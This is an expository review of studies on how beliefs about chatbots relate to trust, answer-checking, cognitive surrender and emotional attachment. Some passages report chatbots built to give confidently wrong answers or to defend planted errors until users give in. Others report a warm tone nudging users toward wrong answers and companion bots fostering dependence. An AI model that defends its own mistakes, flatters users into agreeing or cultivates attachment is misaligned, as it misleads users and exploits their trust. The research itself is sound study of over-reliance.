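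Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured beliefs about ability and mind separately. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could switch. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so it was about as accurate as the current participants' own answers.

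People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched to its answer more often, by roughly three percentage points for every ten points of attributed intelligence. People who attributed more experience (the capacity to feel) to it switched less often, though this link was weaker. The researchers suggest that people may regard an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and so as a bad source of facts. They also note that the pattern could differ for relationship advice, where people may see the capacity to feel as a qualification.

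Belief in ChatGPT's consciousness had a slight negative correlation with switching (r = −0.10), with strong statistical evidence against a positive one. But people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), so measuring only stated trust would have wrongly suggested that they were more likely to take its advice.

None of this establishes that attributing intelligence to a chatbot causes over-reliance, because the finding is a correlation and Colombatto and colleagues count switches to right and wrong advice together. Their averages allow a rough estimate of how well participants told right advice from wrong. With two options, whenever a participant and the advice disagree, exactly one is right. Each was right about 62.5% of the time overall, so each must have been right in about half of the disagreements. Participants switched in 58% of the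 disagreements, which raised their accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. They therefore adopted about 60% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 57% of the wrong advice, a d' of less than 0.1.

People in this task could hardly tell good advice from bad, so those who saw ChatGPT as more intelligent probably accepted advice more readily, rather than being better or worse at judging it. This did them little harm because the advice presented as ChatGPT's was as good as their own answers.

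### Does knowing about AI help?

If people over-rely on chatbots because they don't understand them, those with higher AI literacy should be less eager to use them, or at least more careful. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) supports the first prediction. Across countries and in six further studies, people with lower literacy were typically more inclined to use AI. For example, students who knew less about AI were more willing to use it for their assignments. Most people the researchers polled, and all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company, had expected people with higher literacy to be more inclined to use AI.

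These researchers objected that many existing scales ask people how much they think they know, so they tested knowledge directly, using a 25-item test they wrote and a 17-item test they had Claude and ChatGPT produce. To compare countries, they used an outside index of AI education, skills and jobs.

Tully and colleagues suggest that people with lower AI literacy are keener to use AI because they find it magical and feel awe when it does things that seem to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. They compare this to a conjuring trick, which loses its charm when one learns how it works. Their explanation does not involve overestimating AI, as people with higher literacy thought it more capable and more ethical, and feared it less. In their last experiment, which supports the explanation, they randomly assigned people to consider either tasks that seem to require human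 qualities or tasks that do not. For tasks that do not, the link reversed, and more literate people were keener to use AI.

Wanting to use AI is different from accepting its mistakes. People who use a chatbot more will encounter more of its errors, but they could still be good at catching them. These studies do not test whether they are.

A study of student writers is about the manner of use. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 undergraduates at an American university and sorted them into four types:

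- strategic users (34.3%), who are deliberate and critical about what they take from AI
- instrumental users (30.9%)
- dialogic users (30.4%), who may use AI heavily but keep control of the thinking
- dependent users (4.5%), who let it take over the thinking.

AI literacy predicted which type a student belonged to. Students' beliefs about how useful AI is, and how well they could use it, predicted how much they relied on it.

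Hossain measured literacy with six items on knowledge, evaluation and ethical awareness and seven on the breadth of students' earlier experience with AI, a broader measure than Tully and colleagues' tests of knowledge. The two findings would be compatible even if the measures were identical, because Tully and colleagues studied how willing people are to use AI, while Hossain studied how students use it. A knowledgeable student could use a chatbot less often and more critically. However, the evidence that knowledge leads to more critical use is limited. Only about 17 students were in the dependent group, and in interviews students described moving from dependent towards strategic use with experience, so practice with AI may have produced the literacy.

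Hossain also found that the strategic users had the worst outcomes. The outcome questions asked what students achieved with the help of AI, so a student who wrote a good essay mostly alone would score low. Hossain rightly attributes the result to this flaw in the measure, which could affect any study that relies on users' own reports of how well AI has served them.

Self-rated knowledge did not protect the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments either. Those who considered themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start, but the AI talked them out of their answers just as often as it did other students. They were rating their knowledge of the subject rather than of AI, but the result still gives little support to the idea that feeling well informed makes people harder to mislead.

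### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which people could choose whether to consult a chatbot. Participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with equal confidence.

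In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to one consulted it a little over half the time. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. When they consulted it, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

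Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time, and in the remaining cases they rejected it but gave a different wrong answer. The 73% probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were mistakes that people tend to make on these puzzles anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some participants must have agreed with the chatbot because they had already made the same mistake. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

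Of the traits the researchers measured, trust in AI most strongly predicted how much people's accuracy depended on the chatbot's. In the pooled data, the odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied that ratio by 2.8. Need for cognition, a self-reported taste for effortful thinking, multiplied it by 0.83, and fluid intelligence, measured with a short timed test, by 0.69. People's accuracy therefore depended more on the chatbot's if they trusted AI more, and less if they scored higher on either of the other two traits.

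Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so those who had relied on the chatbot and felt it had gone well may have reported more trust because of that experience. The finding on need for cognition has independent support. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, the AI succeeded about four percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in the trait. Need for cognition is a habit of mind rather than a belief about chatbots, and people may have it whatever they think a chatbot is.

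The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps people reject wrong answers. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When the chatbot was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had not simply become more suspicious of everything it said.

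Signal detection measures, calculated from the rates of following right answers (H) and wrong ones (F), indicate that people given incentives and feedback became much better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones but remained quite willing to accept what it told them. Discrimination (d') was about 0.3 in the control group and 1.2 in the group with incentives and feedback, while the acceptance threshold (c) rose only from −1.0 to −0.8. These figures are not directly comparable with those for advice that contradicts a person's first answer, because participants recorded no answer before they opened the chat.

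Shaw and Nave always combined money with feedback, so we can't tell from their experiment which one helped. Jones and colleagues found that feedback works without money. Effort alone could plausibly help too on these puzzles, because a person who takes the time can often work out the answer, which they couldn't do with an obscure fact.

Participants who were paid for accuracy and given feedback on every answer also did better on the one puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot. Of these participants, 64% solved it, compared with 42% of the control group, so some of their improvement came from trying harder in general. When the chatbot was available but wrong, they solved only 46% of the puzzles, which was worse than they did on their own.

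## Who checks a chatbot's answers

Shaw and Nave's participants could have caught the chatbot's mistakes by thinking harder, but someone who doubts a date or a drug dose usually has to look it up. Even people who know nothing about the subject can verify an answer by checking it against another source before acting on it. Whether beliefs about chatbots predict who verifies answers depends partly on whether researchers ask people about their checking or record it.

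### What people say and what they do

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use a chatbot at least monthly. While 3.9% said they never verify its answers and 1.4% said they always do, the other 94.7% said they verify some of the time, which could mean often or rarely. Their most common methods were searching online and reviewing the sources the chatbot provides.

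Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, recorded how often people checked citations. Through a website, 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. The citations appeared as numbers, and resting the mouse on a number displayed the address of a web page. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. However, 42% of participants did it at least once, so people can say that they sometimes check and still leave most answers unchecked. Even 10% is a generous estimate of checking, because participants could see an address without reading the page.

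Some participants saw citations taken from other people's questions, which were irrelevant to the answer. Participants still trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, though irrelevant citations raised trust less than relevant ones. A chatbot's operator could exploit this, because a list of links reassures people who never look at it.

Participants who looked at the citations trusted the answers less, which Ding and colleagues take as support for the theory that trusting someone means no longer monitoring them. But participants rated their trust after they had the chance to look, so suspicion may have made them look, or an irrelevant address in a citation may have made them suspicious. Participants also had nothing at stake in the answers, and some of the questions, such as whether the Galactic Empire in Star Wars was the largest in science fiction, hardly needed a source.

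### Six questions and a browser extension

People check far more when they have a reason to get the answer right. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a button that opened a Google search, or go to any other website or chatbot. They earned a small bonus for accuracy, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

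On a typical question, about 62% of participants opened at least one page. But 82 of the 199 opened an ordinary website (one that wasn't an AI tool) for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and only 54 did so for some. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. More people seem to think of themselves as selective checkers than the logs show.

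The researchers modelled the probability p that a participant opens an ordinary website as

log [p / (1 − p)] = a + b₁·(trust) + b₂·(literacy) + … + u,

where u is the participant's own tendency to check, which none of the measured traits explains. Its variance was 28.5. In this kind of model, the remaining random variation has a fixed variance of about 3.3, so roughly 90% of the unexplained variation lay between people. Participants were also no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Their checking was mostly a habit, and it did not single out the answers that needed it.

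The table shows how trust, literacy and chatbot warmth were related to what participants did. Each number is the change in log-odds for a one-standard-deviation increase in trust or literacy, or for a warm chatbot instead of a neutral one. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| What the participant did | Trust in chatbots | Self-rated chatbot literacy | Warm chatbot |
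|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the chatbot a message | +0.99* | +0.35 | −0.72 |
| Opened another AI source | −1.18* | +0.39 | +0.24 |
| Opened an ordinary website | −2.72* | +0.58 | −0.59 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was right | +0.54* | −0.15 | +0.66 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.37* | +0.41* | −0.29 |
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | +0.71* | −0.15 | +0.72* |

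Trust had by far the strongest link with checking. Among people with the same underlying tendency to check, one standard deviation more trust went with odds of opening a website that were about 0.07 times as high (coefficient −2.72; e^−2.72 ≈ 0.07). Across the whole sample, a standard approximation puts the odds at about 0.44 times as high, which is still a large difference.

Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude participants already had, but they measured it after the six questions. By then, anyone who had looked things up could have found that the chatbot was often wrong. As in the citation experiment, some of the link may exist because checking lowered trust.

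Trusting participants did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and these differences roughly cancelled out over all the questions. In signal detection terms, trust looks like a lower threshold for accepting an answer and has little to do with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Literacy here means self-rated familiarity with seven terms, including "token", "hallucination" and "transformer", rather than tested knowledge. It did not significantly predict checking, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable link. When the chatbot was wrong, each standard deviation of literacy was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly, but more literate participants were not significantly less likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answer. With four options, a person who rejects the chatbot's answer still has to find the right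 one among the other three, and more literate participants may have been better at this. Yazan and colleagues similarly suggest that literacy affects how people evaluate what they find rather than whether they look. Another possible explanation is that people who know these terms are better at searching.

Participants who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, probably in part because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. For example, the chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela to the biodiversity question, and a user who checked could have found a Wikipedia article that also ranks Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer.

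Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted other AI sources more than others did were more accurate overall. But the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted those sources more. This suggests that people who tend to consult other AI sources are more accurate for some other reason, and not because the sources help. The finding casts doubt on the paper's recommendation to consult them.

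Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed knew about the logging and had a search button in front of them, so they probably checked answers more than they would at home.

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) appears to contradict the link with trust. In its survey of 153 chatbot users, mostly students, agreement with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" had no correlation with agreement that they double-check information before acting on it (r = 0.01). When Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to all ten items, the correlation became −0.12, which is still not significantly different from zero. But a result that changes this much without five respondents is fragile. The survey also measured trust and checking with only one item each, and the checking item may reflect how careful people like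 to think they are. The logged behaviour seems to be better evidence, despite the timing of its trust measure.

### What a friendly tone does

Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a warm or a neutral chatbot, so differences between the groups can be attributed to warmth. The warm chatbot gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants using the warm version had roughly twice the odds of choosing it.

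The effect was significant only for wrong answers, which the researchers emphasise, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66 against 0.72) and narrowly missed significance. A simpler reading is that warmth made people slightly more willing to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Warmth did not significantly change how much they checked or how accurate they were. The finding is one borderline result among many tests, so it needs repeating.

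If the effect is real, it resembles manipulation more than an honest error does, because a friendly tone affects people's answers without giving them a reason to believe the claim. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions, and four of them held it against the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues did not test whether trust or literacy changed the effect of the tone, so the experiment cannot show that any belief protected people from it.

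### Asking the chatbot to check itself

The participants who trusted chatbots most opened fewer outside pages but sent the chatbot more messages. Some were presumably asking it to confirm its own answer.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured over-reliance on a chatbot among 77 participants. The participants ranked items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's output, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and had instructed it to defend them. Participants could use a search engine next to the chat. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's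 work. For the rankings, they measured how much worse participants did with the chatbot than without it.

Software logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and grouped similar stretches of activity lasting 10 to 60 seconds. In the trip-planning task, over-reliant participants pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing them. Participants with low over-reliance pasted one to three and sometimes revised them. They also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. When ranking items, they read its answer once and then worked on their own, while over-reliant participants went back to it for each item.

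Nine over-reliant participants doubted the chatbot's answers. They paused for a long time and then typed a challenge, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" after it had told them that matches were crucial there. The chatbot replied with a justification. One participant recalled explaining their disagreement to it and said "it convinced me". Warnings about chatbots usually aim to make people notice problems, and these participants did, but they then questioned the same chatbot that had made the error. This may seem a sensible way to check if they think of a chatbot as an expert, but a person who understands that it continues the text of the conversation has a reason to expect that its defence may be no better than its first answer. This explanation is a guess, because Liu and colleagues didn't ask participants how they thought chatbots work.

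The setting also encouraged reliance. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers told them to use the chatbot and take the work seriously or risk losing some of their pay. The five patterns are exploratory. The software found 154 groups of behaviour, of which 54 were stable and 18 were associated with especially high or low over-reliance. The researchers then interpreted typical examples by hand.

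Users may read a chatbot's answers carelessly as often as they fail to consult outside sources. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who relied on the AI's advice wrote more detailed responses but failed to check its output thoroughly and missed key information.

### Confidence in the task at hand

Trust in chatbots is a broad attitude, but people at work have to decide whether to check a particular email or piece of code. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people in office and professional jobs for real examples of using AI at work. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 examples they gave.

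People who were more confident that the AI could do the task were less likely to think critically. Each additional point of confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of doing so. The odds were about 1.3 times as high for each additional point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task, and about 1.4 times as high for confidence in one's ability to evaluate the AI's output. General trust in AI did not predict critical thinking once the model included these specific beliefs. Beliefs about ability seem to matter most when they concern the task a person is working on.

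The survey counted a broad range of activities as critical thinking, including refining a prompt or changing the tone of a letter. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing the output with outside sources. Participants reported their own thinking and confidence in the same questionnaire. Most importantly, the researchers did not measure errors. Checking less is sensible on tasks that AI does well, and it harms only people whose confidence is misplaced.

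Many of the reasons participants gave for not thinking critically had little to do with their beliefs about AI. They mentioned a lack of time (44), tasks that seemed too trivial (55) and not knowing enough to judge the output (58). A sales representative with a daily quota said that stopping to consider the AI's output would defeat the purpose of using it.

### Knowing how chatbots work and checking health advice

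Unlike these studies, *Mechanism Awareness and Unverified Reliance on Generative AI for Health Information* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) measured mechanism awareness, which is knowing how a chatbot produces its answers. The researchers recruited adults in Poland through an open link and received 3,348 valid responses, 2,590 of them from people who had used chatbots for health questions. They scored each person's awareness from 0 to 3 using three statements about how chatbots produce answers, and counted "don't know" as not aware. The main outcome was whether people said they followed a chatbot's health advice without checking it independently.

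The researchers report the link as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means that more aware people are less likely to follow advice unchecked. The raw ratio was 0.98, so awareness appeared to make no difference. After the researchers adjusted for seven characteristics, including how often people used chatbots, the ratio was 0.61, which suggests that awareness protects people considerably.

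Both figures could be correct if, for example, people who understand chatbots also use them more, and heavy users check answers less than light users.

| | Aware | Unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are heavy users | 80% | 45% |
| Heavy users who don't check | 25% | 35% |
| Light users who don't check | 5% | 9% |
| Everyone who doesn't check | 21% | about 21% |

The total for the aware group is 80% of 25% plus 20% of 5%, or 21%. The total for the unaware group is 45% of 35% plus 55% of 9%, or 20.7%. Aware people check more than unaware people who use chatbots equally heavily, with odds ratios of 0.62 among heavy users and 0.53 among light users. But a larger share of the aware group are heavy users, which cancels the advantage almost exactly.

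Wójcik and colleagues also asked how much people relied on credibility cues, such as how detailed, coherent and personalised an answer is and whether it agrees with what they already believe. People who relied on these cues more had much higher odds of ending their search after a convincing answer (adjusted odds ratio 3.75). Some of this link is nearly true by definition, because being convinced by an answer and stopping at a convincing answer are almost the same thing. The link still matters for manipulation because these cues, like the length of an answer, can be added to a false claim as easily as to a true one.

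### Is heavy use a cause or a result?

Whether 0.98 or 0.61 is the better guide to what teaching would achieve depends on why awareness and heavy use go together.

Heavy use may be a confounder, meaning that it influences both awareness and checking. Someone who uses chatbots all day for their job may learn how they work and also get used to accepting their answers. If so, holding use constant removes a distortion, and 0.61 is closer to the effect of awareness. In the invented example, teaching the unaware group would leave 45% of them as heavy users but give them the aware group's rates of not checking, so the share who don't check would fall from about 21% to 14%.

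Knowing more about chatbots may also lead to heavier use. People who understand chatbots may find more uses for them, feel more comfortable with them and then grow careless. If so, teaching the unaware group would turn many of them into heavy users, and the share who don't check would stay at 21%. The raw figure would then be the better guide to whether lessons reduce unchecked reliance, because adjusting for heavy use removes one of the lessons' effects.

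A third possibility is that people who don't check answers use chatbots more because skipping the check saves time. If some people become heavy users because they understand the technology and others because they don't check, then the heavy users who lack understanding will mostly be people who don't check. Awareness would then appear to protect heavy users even if it had no effect.

Other studies don't settle the matter. Frequent users in Yazan and colleagues' sample rated their own literacy higher (r = 0.41) and trusted chatbots more (r = 0.33), which fits all of these accounts. The Searchlight poll gives little reason to think that using chatbots makes people more knowledgeable, and little in Tully and colleagues' studies suggests that knowing more leads people to use them. On whether use makes people careless, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues report in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information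 Consumption* that learned dependency on AI makes people's trust a poorer guide to which health information is accurate.

The Polish figures also depend on how one measures use. The odds ratio was 0.61 when Wójcik and colleagues adjusted for how often people used chatbots for any purpose, but 0.81 when they adjusted for how often people used them for health questions. The link between awareness and checking also differed between lighter and heavier users. The researchers conclude that teaching people how chatbots work is not enough to keep them safe.

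All three accounts are consistent with the same table, so a one-time survey cannot distinguish between them. Researchers who taught people how chatbots work in an experiment would have to measure both how much those people went on to use chatbots and how often they checked the answers.

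## Beliefs about the chatbot's feelings and motives, and emotional dependence

Checking facts does not stop people from becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where the chatbot plays a friend or partner, tend to earn more when users stay longer.

A user's belief that a chatbot has feelings or cares about them could contribute to dependence. The user may tell it more, become attached to it, and then find it hard to refuse when it presses them to stay. But people who are already attached may persuade themselves that the chatbot cares, or a warm chatbot may produce the belief and the attachment separately. In both of these cases, correcting the belief might do little to reduce the attachment. To find out how the belief affects dependence, researchers have to change the belief while keeping the chatbot the same.

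### One chatbot, three descriptions

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk with a mental health companion for up to half an hour and judge whether they would recommend it to a friend. Each person first received one of three randomly chosen descriptions of the chatbot. According to Scientific American, some people were told that it was an ordinary text completion program with no motives, some that its training had given it empathy, and some that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell a service. About half of the participants talked to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the others to ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

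The table shows how much the 160 people who used GPT-3 agreed, on average, with four statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative | Told it was caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy | 4.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| The agent is empathetic | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| I felt a personal connection with it | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
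| I want to talk to it again | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Everyone in the table used the same chatbot and was randomly assigned a description of it, so the descriptions caused these differences. This is evidence that believing a chatbot cares makes people feel closer to it. The warning about manipulation seems to have lowered trust, but people who received it felt as connected to the chatbot as those told it had no motives.

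Many participants who were told that the chatbot was manipulative did not believe it. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 44% of them did, compared with 88% of those told that it was caring. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports 24% instead of 44%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about believing that a chatbot is caring than about suspecting its motives.

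With ELIZA, the descriptions made no significant difference to any of the four ratings. Average trust was about 2 out of 7 in every group, and people agreed strongly that the program often made no sense, so a flattering description evidently didn't make up for the chatbot's poor quality.

The gaps look much larger when the researchers group people by the motive they perceived after the conversation. Those who thought GPT-3 had caring motives rated their personal connection at 4.2, compared with 1.8 for those who perceived manipulation. But people were not randomly assigned to these groups, and someone who enjoyed the conversation could have concluded that the chatbot cared.

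The same caution applies to the feedback loop that MIT News describes, in which people who think a chatbot is caring write more warmly and it replies more warmly in turn. The paper's supplement has better evidence for a negative loop. When people perceived the chatbot as manipulative, their messages and GPT-3's replies both became more negative as the conversation went on. When people perceived it as caring, its replies became slightly more positive on one of two measures of sentiment, and the people's messages showed no clear trend.

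A half-hour conversation can't produce dependence, and people who have just been told that a chatbot is empathetic may simply repeat this on a questionnaire. The belief also didn't lead people to talk more, since conversations with GPT-3 were about equally long in all three groups. The researchers did not measure how much people disclosed.

Later experiments also changed what people believed. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labelled as human. Chen and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 470 participants a short video presenting LLMs as companions, which changed the mental capacities those participants attributed to LLMs. Both results support the idea that a description can change how people see or relate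 to a chatbot, though believing that one is talking to a human is different from believing that a machine has feelings.

Attributing feelings to a chatbot seems to matter more for closeness than for trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people who thought a chatbot shared their emotions also found it more humanlike and more similar to themselves, and felt closer to it. The same was true of people who thought it understood their state of mind, and they also trusted it more. These are correlations, but they fit Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people took more advice from ChatGPT if they considered it intelligent, but not if they thought it could feel.

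### Four weeks with a friendlier model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the chatbot instead of the description. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings they could alter. They found a direction v in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, simulating emotion or claiming to have lived through something. They then shifted the model's internal representation of the text, h, along that direction:

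h′ = h + λv.

The model behaves normally at λ = 0, is friendlier when λ is positive, and is colder and more formal when λ is negative. The 2,028 participants, a representative sample of British adults, each talked with one of five versions (λ from −1 to +1) for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics.

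The table compares the friendly versions with the cold ones. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Effect of a friendly version |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
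| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Using a friendly model for a month changed participants' beliefs about AI in general, though most still believed that AI is not truly conscious. In a separate group of 1,506 people, a single conversation had no significant effect on the belief that AI really is conscious.

A chatbot's manner can therefore lead users both to believe it is conscious and to become attached to it. In a survey, believers would then be more attached even if their belief had no effect on attachment. The trial can't show whether the chatbot's manner affected attachment partly through this belief, because the researchers randomised the manner and measured beliefs about consciousness only at the end.

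It also gives little support to the idea that people need to believe a chatbot has feelings before they confide in it. Comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, and the friendly versions raised it by only 2.5 points. People may even find it easier to tell something embarrassing to a listener they think can't judge them.

There is better evidence that confiding leads to attachment. Participants who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more (+8.6) and felt better understood (+3.5) than those who discussed politics. Reliance included wanting to take their problems to the chatbot between sessions. The gap in reliance grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. This comparison is experimental, but it tests the effect of the conversation's topic, which is not exactly the same as how much each person revealed.

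Attachment also grew while enjoyment faded. In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, with most of the rise in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" without "liking", a pattern known from research on addiction. They sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking had each risen or fallen, and 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The method puts everyone in one of four groups, however small the changes, so the 23% is not a rate of dependence. The comparison between versions is more useful. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up wanting the chatbot more while liking it less.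 When the friendly versions also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11 people.

The friendly versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connectedness, anxiety or depression. The trial shows that a chatbot's manner can cause mild attachment within a month, but not that it displaces other relationships.

Attachment peaked at a warmth level of about λ = 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on this scale. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, not far below the peak.

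### Who becomes attached

Trials can also help identify the users most at risk. Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In exploratory analyses, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more emotionally dependent on it, and people who generally form strong attachments tended to be lonelier. People who used the chatbot more also tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it.

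The trial randomly assigned the voice and topic, but not how much people trusted or used the chatbot, so these links are correlations. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, cite the trial as evidence that people can become unusually attached to chatbots, but note that it had no control group that didn't use AI.

In their own experiment, they randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. After each week, participants answered 22 questions about whether Replika (or the game) had experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness. They also rated how much it had helped or harmed their relationships with other people.

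Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But people who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their relationships (ρ = 0.52, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). People who wanted company more on the first day, before they knew which task they would get, later saw Replika as more humanlike (ρ = 0.40).

Guingrich and Graziano combined these links in a mediation model, which divides the association between wanting company and social impact into a part that runs through the belief and a part that does not:

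total = c′ + a × b = 0.13 + 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.29.

Here a is the link between the wish for company and seeing Replika as humanlike, b is the link between that belief and the reported impact, and c′ is the remaining direct link between the wish for company and the impact. The path through the belief (0.16) accounts for a little over half of the total. This fits the idea that the belief has effects of its own, but the researchers measured belief and impact in the same surveys, so either could have come first.

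The control group gives another reason for doubt. People attributed some mind even to the word games, and those who attributed more also reported a larger impact on their relationships (b = 0.31, almost the same as for Replika). Some participants may simply give high ratings to everything. But the link between wanting company and seeing a mind was specific to Replika, and was close to zero for the games.

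The impact was also not necessarily harmful. People who saw Replika as more humanlike mostly said that it had improved their relationships, but scores on a separate 18-item scale of social health were not linked to this belief. Users who report such improvements could be right, mistaken, or defending a habit.

### Attached to something they call a program

Users' accounts are mixed on whether emotional dependence requires a belief that the chatbot has feelings. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius and colleagues (2022) analysed Reddit posts by Replika users and described an emotional dependence in which people felt that Replika had needs and emotions they had to look after. For these users, attributing feelings to the chatbot seems to have contributed to the dependence.

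Participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of relationships with digital companions, formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. Kirk and colleagues found a milder version of this, in which participants grew more attached even though most did not believe that AI is conscious.

People can presumably miss a chatbot as they miss a routine, or because the conversations made them feel better. Feeling understood may be enough to make them miss it. In *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, Dolan (2026) describes research in which people tended to feel close to a chatbot because they felt understood and validated. A user can feel understood while knowing that a program produced the words, much as a reader can feel understood by a novel whose author doesn't know them.

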